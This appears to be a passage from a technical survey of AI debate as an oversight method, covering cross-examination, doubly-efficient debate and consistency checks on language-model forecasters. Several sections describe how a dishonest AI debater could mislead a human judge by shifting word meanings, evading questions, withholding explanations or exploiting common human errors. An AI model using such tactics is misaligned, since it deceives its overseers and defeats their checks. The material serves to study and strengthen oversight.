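"The iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice and the air together. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and air weighs almost nothing, so the total doesn't change when the air escapes. The phrase could also refer only to the volume of ice below the waterline, which increases because the bubble no longer takes up space there.

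If Bob, who is honest, challenges the first part, Alice says she meant the ice alone, which makes the claim true. If he challenges the second part, she says she meant the ice and air together, which makes the inference valid. But neither meaning makes both parts true. Philosophers call a similar trick the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that sounds the same.

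Bob can try to explain the trick to the judge, but he has few characters to do it in, and Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. The judge can't just penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too, and they would never get to the argument if they had to settle every ambiguity in advance. In this example, "weight" can mean the force with which an object presses down or its mass multiplied by the strength of gravity, and the two differ slightly because air holds the iceberg up a little.

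In the medieval game, a respondent can always stay consistent if each statement keeps the same meaning throughout. Alice has even more freedom because she lets the meaning vary. She doesn't need to imagine a possible situation in which all her claims are true, because she never lets the judge compare them with their meanings fixed.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes's first idea was to make debaters write down in advance every claim they would need. She dropped it because nobody can foresee every question a hostile opponent might ask. Paul Christiano discussed the problem with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater who doesn't know what the debater learned later.

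In cross-examination, the system saves a copy of Alice each time she makes a statement. Bob can later ask the copy a question about that statement, and it answers without knowing how the debate has gone since. The question and the answer are each limited to 200 characters. Bob may ask the same question a moderate number of times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The question and that answer then take the place of an argument from him. The judge reads only the exchange Bob shows, so the rest of the questioning takes none of the judge's time.

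Cross-examination defines a statement's meaning as whatever the debater would have said it meant immediately after making it. Two of Burley's respondents may innocently give different answers because their opponents asked about different things first. Cross-examination removes this source of disagreement because every copy starts from the same moment and gets the same question.

For example, in a debate about counting primes, Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, and Bob says there are eight. The debate narrows to her claim that five of these primes are no larger than 10. She supports this by saying there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

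The primes up to 5 are 2, 3 and 5, so her first figure is right. Whether her second is right depends on what "between" means. If the range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, and the figure is right, but she has counted 5 twice, so the two figures don't add up to the number of primes up to 10. If the range excludes 5, she can add the figures, but the second is wrong because the range contains only one prime, 7.

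Bob first asks the copy of Alice to define "between 5 and 10" using inequality signs. The copy defines it as greater than 5 and at most 10. Bob then challenges the claim that this range contains two primes, and the judge can see that it contains only one. If the copy had included 5, Bob would have challenged the addition instead.

### Answering steadily or unsteadily

Alice's copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. Alice can plan for her copies to give the same answer every time or let their answers vary.

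If Alice's copies always say "the iceberg's displacement" means the ice alone, Bob attacks the inference, because more ice below the waterline doesn't make water spill over. If they always say it means the ice and air together, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. When Alice tries to switch to the other meaning, he shows the judge what her copy said.

If the copies answer at random, Bob can ask several times and show that they disagree. Ten copies that each choose between two answers by coin toss will give both answers 99.8 percent of the time. If each copy gives the same answer nine times out of ten, both will turn up about 65 percent of the time. Even if only the usual answer turns up, Bob can treat it as what Alice meant, attack the part of her argument that it makes false, and quote it if she changes her mind.

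Alice can therefore always give a legal reply, but no consistent reply saves her argument. The rules make her settle on one story early enough for Bob to find the flaw in it, though she can still keep that story consistent, as a well-prepared liar does. As in the first prime-counting example, she loses only if the flaw leads to something the judge can check.

### Arguments too long to write down

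Barnes and colleagues also argued for cross-examination on theoretical grounds. Irving and colleagues had shown that ordinary debate can settle every question in PSPACE. It can't settle any others, because a computer with about as much memory as the transcript takes up could work out the winner by trying every possible debate in turn.

With cross-examination, debate can settle every question in NEXP. This class contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer could check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long. Computer scientists believe NEXP is larger than PSPACE.

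The argument resembles the prime-counting example. Suppose a program runs for 2ⁿ steps, and at each step its memory holds more than the judge could read in the whole debate. Alice makes a false claim about how the program ends. She has to say what the memory contained halfway through, and Bob picks the half that contains the error. They repeat this until one step is left, which takes *n* rounds.

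Without cross-examination, this method fails because Alice can describe the memory only briefly, and a huge number of exact states may fit her description. If Bob challenges the first half, she says she meant a state the program could have reached by then, and if he challenges the second half, she says she meant one that leads to her false ending. After a couple of rounds, her descriptions of the start and end of the disputed stretch are also vague, and no practical number of questions will show Bob which half is wrong.

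Now suppose that Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate about any single bit of the memory at any step. If the copy has a usual answer to each such question, the answers form a complete record of the computation. Nobody could write the record out, but Alice is committed to it. Since the record ends in a false result, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob directs the debate to that step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If Alice stands by the record, the judge sees the mistake. If she changes a bit, Bob asks the copy about that bit several times and shows the judge that its usual answer contradicts hers.

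This argument assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The researchers never expected to have such debaters, but they hoped that AI systems might know shortcuts through very long arguments. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano called that hope overly optimistic. They wrote that if an honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that can be verified with that much power.

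### Knowing what the opponent knows

In the prime-counting debate, Bob asked Alice what she meant by "between". He can't do this for the long computation, because he would have to ask about every bit at every step. The argument therefore assumes he already knows how her copies would answer, or how often they would give each answer if their answers vary.

The researchers justified this by planning to use two copies of the same AI model as debaters. A reader of the write-up pointed out that two copies might not know the same things. If two copies of a person race to solve different puzzles, each will concentrate on their own, even if they can see both. Another participant replied that a single model could do the computation for both sides, with a separate output for each, so that each side has access to the other's internal calculations. Barnes gave Filan the same explanation. The participant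 who replied was fairly uncertain about the details, but less so than about whether the whole approach would work.

Shared knowledge may also make training unstable. Alice wants her copies to agree, but she doesn't want Bob to predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues compared this to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, but the other team can foresee and beat any move they agree on. The researchers thought cross-examination might have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. Training might then keep shifting between strategies without settling on honest ones.

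### What the judge should assume

The researchers told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. A debater should therefore lose if the judge finds compelling evidence that they have lied or been misleading, and the judge can accept as true any claim both debaters agree on. Looking for evidence of a lie is often much easier than weighing two long arguments.

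The assumption will sometimes be false, especially early in training, when both debaters may be dishonest. Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't affect which strategy is best. If an honest debater beats every kind of dishonest debater more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, no matter how judges decide between two dishonest debaters.

They were less sure what would happen during training. If only complete honesty wins, a system gets no reward for becoming somewhat more honest and may never become completely honest. One reader thought it might, because when both debaters lie, the one who lies more blatantly will probably get caught first, so lying less should be rewarded. The reader added that this depends on how much judges reward a debater for being right about minor points, because a debater who is about to be caught will start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

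### When an honest debater slips

Cross-examination can hurt an honest debater too, because the opponent can choose which answer to show. Suppose Bob's copies give a wrong or careless answer 2 percent of the time, and Alice asks one of her questions ten times. The chance that all ten answers are right is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent, so Alice gets at least one wrong answer about 18 percent of the time. If she asks five questions ten times each, the chance rises to about 64 percent.

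The judge sees only the answer Alice picked and can't tell whether Bob gives it one time in ten or nine times in ten. The judge believes that one debater never misleads, so Bob's slip looks like proof that he is the liar. He can object that it was a slip, but Alice would say the same if he caught her in one.

Showing the judge all ten answers would largely remove this risk. If Bob's slips are independent, the chance that at least half of his ten answers are wrong is less than one in a million. Alice would gain nothing, because ten answers would also show what her copies usually say, which Bob needs to know to attack her argument. But the judge would have to read up to 2,000 characters for each question or trust someone else to count the answers that mean the same thing.

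The change would not help if every copy misread the question in the same way. Honest debaters can also use a word in two senses without noticing. One reader of the write-up gave the example of a symbol that stands for 2 in one place and 4 in another because the debater has squared it. The reader thought the context would probably make the meaning clear, but the judge in these debates concentrates on the last round, and the clarifying context may be in an earlier one.

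### Refusing to be pinned down

A copy asked whether it agrees with a claim can reply that the question is badly framed and the claim is neither true nor false, instead of giving a definite answer. Honest debaters sometimes need this reply. For example, an honest debater asked whether the king of France is bald would answer that France has no king.

Barnes and colleagues dealt with this by letting Bob use the reply against Alice. If Alice's copy won't say whether a claim is true, Alice shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later, because Bob can show the judge that her copy refused to endorse it. An honest debater who thinks a claim is badly framed has no need to rely on it. If the copy keeps dodging, Bob can rephrase the question to meet its complaints and then quote its replies as evidence of evasion. The researchers still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat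 cross-examination.

The OpenAI researchers first asked judges whether a claim was true, and later asked which of two answers to a question was better. An answer that explains what is wrong with the question can then beat a plain yes or no.

A debater who says very little is also hard to catch in a lie. *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020) imagines a rule under which the first debater to say something the judge recognises as false loses. Two AI systems debate the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. One system gives a wrong total and refuses to explain it. The other gives the right total and says what each half of the list adds up to. The judge can't check any of these figures. The system that refused to explain has given its opponent less to attack, and it wins because it answered first and judges have learned that whoever answers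 first is usually right.

Christiano replied that the rules already discouraged silence, because judges should assume that a debater could have defended any statement the opponent left unchallenged. If only one debater gives reasons and the other doesn't challenge them, the debater who gave reasons wins. A dishonest debater can then win with bad reasons until the opponent learns to challenge them. Christiano also admitted that nobody knew exactly how much confidence a judge should place in an unchallenged statement.

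### Cross-examining people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the researchers needed a substitute. In one version, both debaters discuss in advance how they would answer questions about their statements. If Alice later gives an answer that Bob didn't expect, they go back to the round when she made the statement, she commits to the new answer, and they replay the debate from there. If they reach the end without going back, each has correctly predicted every answer that mattered, just as if both had committed to those answers at the start. The method relies on good faith because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

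The other version used teams of two, and the researchers had not tested it when they described it. Alice's and Bob's partners leave the room, and the debaters write notes on what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Bob suspects that Alice has adapted an answer to suit the later debate, he can challenge it:

1. Alice's partner reads the debate and the notes up to the point where she made the original statement, and answers the same question.
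2. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and sees both answers, without being told who gave which.
3. If Bob's partner correctly guesses which answer came from Alice's partner, Bob's team wins.

If Alice is changing her answers to suit the moment, they should differ from her partner's. But readers quickly noticed that if the two answers are the same, Bob's partner can only guess which is which, and will be right half the time. A dishonest team should therefore challenge an honest one whenever it thinks its chance of persuading the judge is below 50 percent. Making the team that guesses wrong lose the debate wouldn't remove this incentive. A second reader called this a fatal flaw and concluded that a baseless challenge must have almost no chance of succeeding.

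The second reader suggested using yes-or-no questions instead. Bob would win if Alice and her partner gave different answers, and nobody would have to guess. This has problems of its own:

- Bob could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that even two honest teammates might disagree, such as a variation on whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.
- Alice and her partner could agree always to say yes. The proposer replied that Bob could word his questions so that a yes helped his case. Another reader suggested randomly reversing the question for one of them, but this works only if they can't tell that it has happened.
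- Yes-or-no questions reveal less. Imagine a game in which Alice thinks of a word and Bob tries to guess it. She can cheat by never choosing one and giving answers that always leave many words possible. Asking her partner to name the word would expose this, but a yes-or-no question might not.

Another objection applies to both human teammates and AI copies. Alice's partner could predict how the debate will go and give the answer Alice will need later. Cross-examination therefore works only if the partner can't guess which part of the argument the opponent will attack. Nobody in the discussion answered this objection. An honest debater who can predict the partner's answers could attack the other part instead, but then each side is trying to outguess the other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

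By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had simplified the team version. The partner reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the opponent's questions about it, so nobody has to guess who wrote what. Debaters have a reason to write clear notes, because a partner who misunderstands the notes will give damaging answers.

To find people who could break the rules, Barnes also advertised in August 2020 for volunteers who were good at physics, argument and deception. They would play dishonest debaters against honest ones the team had trained. Judges had five minutes for the final round. To qualify, they had to answer all five questions in a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

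Barnes and Christiano listed cross-examination as their solution to ambiguity and the structured rounds as their solution to evasion. But they found that dishonest debaters could often win by making obfuscated arguments, without dodging questions or changing the meaning of their words.

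## Cross-examination in doubly-efficient debate

OpenAI's researchers had argued that cross-examination could settle exponentially long computations, but only if the debaters had unlimited computing power. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which drops that assumption for the honest debater only. It is called "doubly" efficient because the honest debater should need little more computing power than solving the problem alone would take, and the judge should need very little. Prover-estimator debate and the 2026 protocol with a sensitivity check both build on this work.

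The motivating example for doubly-efficient debate is an AI system that drafts laws and contracts. Every passage has to be right, because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read every draft during training would cost far too much. The goal is to train the system on contracts of any length while showing people only a small, fixed number of sentences from each.

### Computations that consult people

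Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a task as a computation that runs for *T* steps and writes a 0 or a 1 at each step. At most steps, a fixed rule determines what to write. The rules can be instructions in ordinary language. At the remaining steps, the computation queries the human-judgement oracle, which stands in for the human judge and returns an answer. For a contract, the query might be "Could a reader misunderstand this clause?"

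The debaters predict how people would answer, using what they learned in training. Only the judge asks real people, so the amount of human input needed for training depends on how many questions the judge asks, not on how much the debaters compute. After training, the system no longer consults people, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

Complexity theorists already had methods by which a single untrusted system can convince a weak judge of the result of a long computation. But these methods need a precise mathematical definition of every step, and they fail in general when some steps consult a black box such as human judgement. Debate handles such steps by adding an opponent who looks for mistakes. A later paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), gives methods that need only one system when the computation's result stays the same even if some of the black box's answers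 are wrong.

### Writing out every step

The simplest doubly-efficient protocol repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until one step remains, as in OpenAI's argument about long computations. A million-step computation takes about twenty rounds. But the judge has to check a complete description of the computer's memory in each round, which for a contract could mean reading twenty long documents.

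Cross-examination removes most of this reading:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, line by line.
2. Bob names one line that he says is wrong, and the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks whether the disputed one is right. If it depends on human judgement, the judge asks a person that one question.

Suppose Alice claims that the numbers 4, 7, 1, 9, 3, 6, 2 and 8 add up to 41. The true sum is 40. She writes the running totals 4, 11, 12, 21, 25, 31, 33 and 41. Bob says the fifth total is wrong. The judge adds the fifth number, 3, to the fourth total, 21, and gets 24 instead of 25, so Alice loses.

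If Alice could answer after hearing Bob's objection, she would say that the fourth total was 22, which makes 25 correct. If Bob then objected to the 22, she would say that the third total was 13. So she has to be committed to the whole list before he chooses a line.

Alice can commit to her answers by handing over the list, but the judge can also question separate copies of her that cannot communicate. With a language model, this means running several copies, or asking the same model again with the earlier messages removed. The judge asks one copy for the fourth total and another for the fifth. The first copy doesn't know which of the two Bob is disputing. If it says 22 and he is disputing the fourth, Alice loses, because 12 plus 9 is 21. The copies can be sure of not contradicting one another only if they all work from the same list, and every list that ends in 41 contains a mistake.

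Bob can find the mistake by doing the sum himself and naming the first total that differs from his own. All the earlier totals agree with his, so the one he names cannot follow from them. The same method works for any computation that Bob can carry out.

A medieval respondent could defend a false statement indefinitely by inventing whatever else he needed to keep his answers consistent with it. Alice can also write whatever she likes, so the protocol always allows her a reply. But a rule or a human answer determines what each line of her record should be, so if every line is correct, the result cannot be false.

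The honest debaters' computing time grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, where the log *T* factor comes from keeping track of the current position. The judge's time grows in proportion to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle, and the judge asks people at most one question. Doubling the length of the computation therefore adds very little to the judge's work, because Bob's line number becomes only one binary digit longer.

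Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits the judge has to read in a protocol of this kind. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, which is a network of simple logical operations, and Bob names one gate. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which take about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. They also proved that no protocol can do much better, since a judge needs to read about 20 bits for any question whose answer depends on all of a million input bits. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

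The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she makes no mistakes. If she gets one line in 10,000 wrong on average, a record of 10,000 lines will contain at least one mistake about 63 percent of the time. Bob can then win by pointing out a mistake, even if her conclusion is true.

### When people disagree

People often answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a protocol in which the oracle's answers are random, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear flaws in their methods, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so the result can vary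 between runs. Alice claims that the result is "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and Bob disputes this.

At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next answer is yes. For example, she says there is a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
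3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer counts as yes. Otherwise it counts as no.
4. Bob lets the debate continue or stops it to dispute Alice's probability.

If the copies give 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and the debaters keep only the fractional part, 0.33. This is below 0.75, so they treat the study as flawed and leave it out. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer at the last step decides who wins.

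Without the random number, Alice could cheat without stating a false probability. She could truthfully say 75 percent and then always choose the answer that helped her, claiming when necessary that the unlikely one had come up. Bob would have nothing to dispute. Adding the two numbers prevents this because the result is random if either number is, provided that neither debater can choose a number after seeing the other's, which the separate copies ensure. Alice also has to state her probability before she learns the numbers, or she could adjust it to get the answer she wants.

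If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many people the disputed question. Alice loses if their answers differ too much from the probability she gave; otherwise, Bob loses.

### How much error the judge allows

An honest Alice estimates her probabilities from a limited number of simulated answers, so they are never exactly right. If the judge required exact probabilities, Bob could win by disputing any step. The judge therefore rules against her only when the error reaches a set threshold.

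The threshold depends on a number *K*, which measures how sensitive the computation is to changes in people's answers. If the probability of a yes to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by less than *K* points. *K* is low for computing the share of people who say yes, but very high for computing whether the number of people who say yes is odd, because one changed answer reverses the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that there is little point in doing such a sensitive computation accurately, since no survey could measure the answers well enough.

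The protocol sets *d* to 150 times *K*, rounded up, and derives its margins from *d*. Its rules state the judge's margin, and the proof in the appendix to Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives the margins for the two honest debaters:

| Participant | Margin | When *K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Alice states a probability that is off by less than | 1/(8*d*) | 1/1,200 |
| The judge rules against Alice if the survey differs from her figure by at least | 1/(4*d*) | 1/600 |
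| Honest Bob stops the debate if his estimate differs from Alice's by at least | 1/(2*d*) | 1/300 |

These margins protect an honest player in either role. For *K* = 1, let one unit be 1/1,200. Suppose that Bob's estimate, the judge's survey and, if she is honest, Alice's figure are each less than one unit from the truth. If Alice is honest, the survey differs from her figure by less than two units, so she passes. If Bob is honest, he stops the debate only when his estimate is at least four units from Alice's figure. Her figure is then more than three units from the truth, so the survey differs from it by more than two, and she loses.

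The errors that honest Bob lets pass are each below 1/150. Since *K* is 1, errors of that size at every step would together change the probability of the final result by less than 1/150. If the true answer is yes, the computation outputs yes at least 66.7 percent of the time. Subtracting 1/150 leaves 66 percent. Allowing a 2 percent chance that one of Alice's estimates is badly off, and another 2 percent for the judge's survey, leaves about 63 percent. The theorem guarantees 60 percent for an honest Alice and at most 40 percent for a dishonest one. Repeating the debate and going by the majority makes the verdict more reliable, since an honest debater who wins 60 percent of single debates wins the majority of 101 about 98 percent of the time.

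### What the numbers mean in practice

The judge's survey needs 192*d*² ln 100 answers. For *K* = 1, that is about 19.9 million answers to settle one disputed step. This number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, as the theorem guarantees, but it is far too large to be practical. Doubling *K* to 2 quadruples it. *K* can be almost as large as the number of steps in the computation, and the protocol saves the judge work only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of that number.

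Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose constants that make the proof simple, and a sharper statistical bound would cut the survey to about 3.3 million answers. Also widening the margins, by setting *d* = 10 instead of 150, would cut it to about 15,000, but the honest debater's guaranteed chance of winning would drop to 54 percent. A survey of 100 people, which a developer might actually run, would typically miss a true figure of 75 percent by about four points, or about 26 times the judge's threshold for *K* = 1.

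The debaters must also estimate human answers very precisely. In the proof, each honest debater simulates about 50 million human answers per step for a computation of 1,000 steps. A language model might instead state the probability of an answer directly, but it would have to predict how people answer to within a twelfth of a percentage point.

The margins allow for chance variation in people's answers, but not for mistakes that most people make. If most people wrongly think a sound study is flawed, Alice has to predict their mistake to win. In slides on the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

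The theorem is well supported. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced that the proof checker Lean had verified a version of it, though he called the paper "just a baby step". The verified version uses different constants and takes its random numbers from an outside source, so it doesn't cover the step in which the debaters produce them together.

### The price of writing everything out

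Alice has to write out the entire argument, even though the judge reads almost none of it. This protects an honest Bob from obfuscated arguments. Alice cannot rely on a sub-claim that nobody has worked out, because Bob can check each step.

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice also loses the main advantage of the original proposal, in which debaters expand only the part of an argument that they disagree about. In a paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a significant sacrifice" and illustrate it with an AI system that writes a large change to a program. In a debate that focuses on disagreements, Bob says that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob questions a call to a software library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the live system uses a different version, which the judge can quickly check.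 Alice never has to defend the rest of the code. In doubly-efficient debate, she has to document every piece of it in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism before Bob makes it.

The requirement also limits the protocol to questions where people could, with enough time, check the whole argument themselves. An AI system might reach a correct answer without being able to write out its reasoning in steps that people could check. It would then be unable to defend the answer, like the debater who knows that a number is composite but cannot name a factor.

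Alice can supply part of the argument herself. The researcher who asks about caffeine could leave the plan to her, and she would have to justify each step before carrying it out. The theorem extends to this case, but it assumes an honest Alice already has a good plan and doesn't count the work of finding one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an honest debater can always have an efficient strategy when nobody can write out the full argument. Prover-estimator debate returns to splitting claims into parts and attaches a probability to each part.

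## Bets against inconsistent forecasts

In doubly-efficient debate, the judge tests Alice's probabilities by surveying people. A judge can't test forecasts this way, but a questioner can still check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that a bridge will close this year and a 60 percent chance that it will stay open. If she will bet at these odds, a questioner can sell her two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the bridge closes and one that pays a dollar if it stays open. He collects $1.20 and pays out $1 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees one side a profit a Dutch book.

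The same mistake also worsens the forecaster's score. Under squared-error scoring, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster loses the square of the difference between this number and her probability. If the bridge closes, she loses (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 on one forecast and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 on the other, for a total of 0.52. If it stays open, the two losses swap and the total is the same. If she had said 50 percent for each, she would have lost 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way.

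### De Finetti's result

Forecasts are coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible situations would produce all of them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that, for any finite list of forecasts, some combination of bets guarantees a profit against them exactly when they are incoherent. When forecasts are scored, there is also a coherent set that scores better than any given incoherent set whatever happens, while no set is certain to outscore a coherent one.

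De Finetti used squared errors. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved the scoring result for every proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she believes. Absolute error is not proper, because someone who believes 60 percent expects to lose 0.48 if she reports 60 percent but only 0.40 if she reports 100 percent.

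Their example has two events, one of which includes the other, such as a victory of any size and a landslide. One forecaster gives 90 percent to a victory and 60 percent to a landslide. Another gives 55 percent to a victory and 95 percent to a landslide, which is incoherent because every landslide is a victory. The coherent forecaster has a lower total squared error in all three possible outcomes. The totals are 0.17 against 0.205 after a landslide, 0.37 against 1.105 after a narrow win, and 1.17 against 1.205 after a defeat.

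Squared error also measures the size of each contradiction. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to *x* more or less than 1, the avoidable loss is *x*²/2. The bridge forecaster was off by 20 points, so the avoidable loss is 0.02. A forecaster who says 70 and 31 percent is off by one point and has an avoidable loss of 0.00005, which is 400 times smaller.

A forecaster whose answers are coherent so far can always answer the next question coherently, for much the same reason as Burley's respondent. Her answers all fit some assignment of probabilities to the possible situations, and that assignment also gives a probability for any new event. Finding a coherent answer can be hard, though. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), deciding whether a list of probabilities for logical statements is coherent is NP-complete, even for some kinds of statement whose ordinary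 consistency is easy to check.

Forecasts can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance today but expects to give it 50 percent tomorrow, averaged over what she might learn. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the share of her money that a bettor can be certain of winning by offering her a sequence of contracts, each of which she considers fair at the time. If the two probabilities differ by *D*, that share is *D*/(1 + *D*), so he can take a sixth of her money when the difference is 20 points.

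### Can the questioner always win?

A coherent forecaster gives the questioner no risk-free bet, but he can still make risky bets that her forecasts are wrong. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) turns this into a test. In each round, the forecaster announces a probability *p*, the questioner chooses a stake *s*, and both then see whether the event happens. He gains *s*(1 − *p*) if it does and loses *sp* if it doesn't. If *p* is 70 percent and he stakes 10, he gains 3 or loses 7. A negative stake is a bet against the event.

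The questioner starts with one unit of money and must never risk going into debt. If he multiplies his money many times over, the forecasts fail the test. If the forecaster announces the true probabilities, the questioner has at most a 1 percent chance of ever multiplying his money by 100.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can protect herself too. Suppose the questioner has to reveal, before she speaks, the stake *S*(*p*) he would choose for every probability *p* she might announce. Suppose also that *S* is continuous, so that a tiny change in her forecast never makes his stake jump. Vovk and colleagues proved that she can then always pick a forecast at which he gains nothing:

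1. If *S*(1) is positive, she announces 1. He has bet on the event at a price of 1, so he gains nothing if it happens and loses his stake if it doesn't.
2. If *S*(0) is negative, she announces 0. He has bet against an event she already gives no chance, so he gains nothing if it doesn't happen and loses if it does.
3. Otherwise *S* is zero or positive at 0 and zero or negative at 1. Because it is continuous, it must be zero at 0, at 1 or somewhere in between. She announces that probability, and he stakes nothing.

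For example, a questioner might bet on an event whenever a forecaster gives it a probability below 65 percent and against it whenever she gives a higher one, with smaller stakes the closer her forecast is to 65 percent. She can avoid the bet by forecasting 65 percent, and she doesn't need to know why he chose that figure.

The forecaster can find the right forecast quickly, using a search described in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025). She checks *p* = 1, then *p* = 0, and if neither works, she repeatedly halves the range that contains the zero. Ten halvings narrow the range to about a thousandth.

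The result also holds for forecasts about many linked events. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) gives Leonid Levin's proof for a forecaster who announces a probability for every possible outcome at once. Her forecasts are coherent by construction, so the questioner finds neither a Dutch book nor a winning bet, as long as she knows his rule and it has no jumps.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

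Defensive forecasts can be useless. Perdomo and Recht consider a test that only compares the average forecast with how often an event happens, such as a basketball player making a free throw. Under this test, a forecaster using the defensive method predicts, with certainty, whatever happened last time. If the player alternates between scoring and missing, and the forecaster starts by predicting a miss, she is wrong about every shot. Yet after 100 shots, her average forecast and the player's success rate are both exactly 50 percent, so she passes the test.

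A stricter test requires calibration, meaning that events a forecaster calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is calibrated even if she never looks at the sky. Vovk and colleagues note this weakness and suggest letting the stakes depend on the information available that day. A questioner who bets more on rain when the sky is dark forces her to take the clouds into account. Defensive forecasts are therefore only as informative as the questioner's test requires.

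A questioner whose stake may jump as the forecast changes can sometimes guarantee a profit if the outcome depends on the forecast. In a counterexample by the statistician Philip Dawid, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. The questioner stakes 1 on the event if the forecast is below 50 percent and 1 against it otherwise. He wins at least 0.5 every round, because every possible forecast is wrong by at least that much. If his stake had to change gradually, it would pass through zero near 50 percent, and the forecaster could announce the forecast at which it was zero, so he would win nothing.

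Randomising restores the forecaster's protection. Suppose she tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 49.9 and 50.1 percent, and the outcome is already fixed when the coin lands. If the event happens, the questioner wins 0.501 on the lower forecast or loses 0.499 on the higher one. If it doesn't happen, he loses 0.499 on the lower forecast or wins 0.501 on the higher one. His average gain is 0.001 a round. Vovk proved that the forecaster can always protect herself in this way, with forecasts as close together as she likes. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had already shown in 1998 that randomised forecasts can be calibrated for any sequence of rainy and dry days, a result that *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) calls surprising.

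In a debate, the truth of a claim doesn't depend on the probability a debater gives it, so a questioner cannot rely on outcomes that change with the forecast, as Dawid did. Randomising forecasts would also make separate copies of a debater disagree, which is a risk under cross-examination. But a gap of 0.2 points incurs almost no penalty when the penalty depends on the size of the gap.

### Checking language models for consistency

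Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether language models give coherent forecasts and whether the more coherent models are also more accurate. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 more a model had written from news articles. All the questions were about events after the models' training data ended, and the researchers knew the outcomes.

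OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned these into sets of related questions. It could write the opposite or a paraphrase of one question, or combine two to ask whether both events would happen, whether at least one would, or whether the second would happen given the first. The researchers used a model to rank combinations by relevance and exclude unrelated pairings, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected sets whose questions did not have the intended logical relation. The forecasting models answered each question separately, so they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

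The researchers' arbitrage measure treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A trader who moves the price of a claim from *p* to *p′* earns log(*p′*/*p*) if the claim turns out true and log((1 − *p′*)/(1 − *p*)) if it turns out false. The forecaster's penalty is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If the forecaster gives 60 percent to both a claim and its negation, the trader moves both prices to 50 percent. The trader then loses 0.182 on whichever turns out true and earns 0.223 on the other, for a guaranteed profit of 0.041.

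For a claim with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, the penalty is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

Forecasts of 50 percent for an event and 60 percent for its opposite give a loss of 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 50 and 51 percent give a loss of 0.0001. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent miss a total of 100 by ten points, as 50 and 60 do, but their loss is 0.057. The loss is larger because errors matter more near certainty, where a 1 percent forecast should mean that the event almost never happens.

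The models often failed the checks. On questions from the forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58 percent of the checks on opposites and 24 percent of those on "both events".

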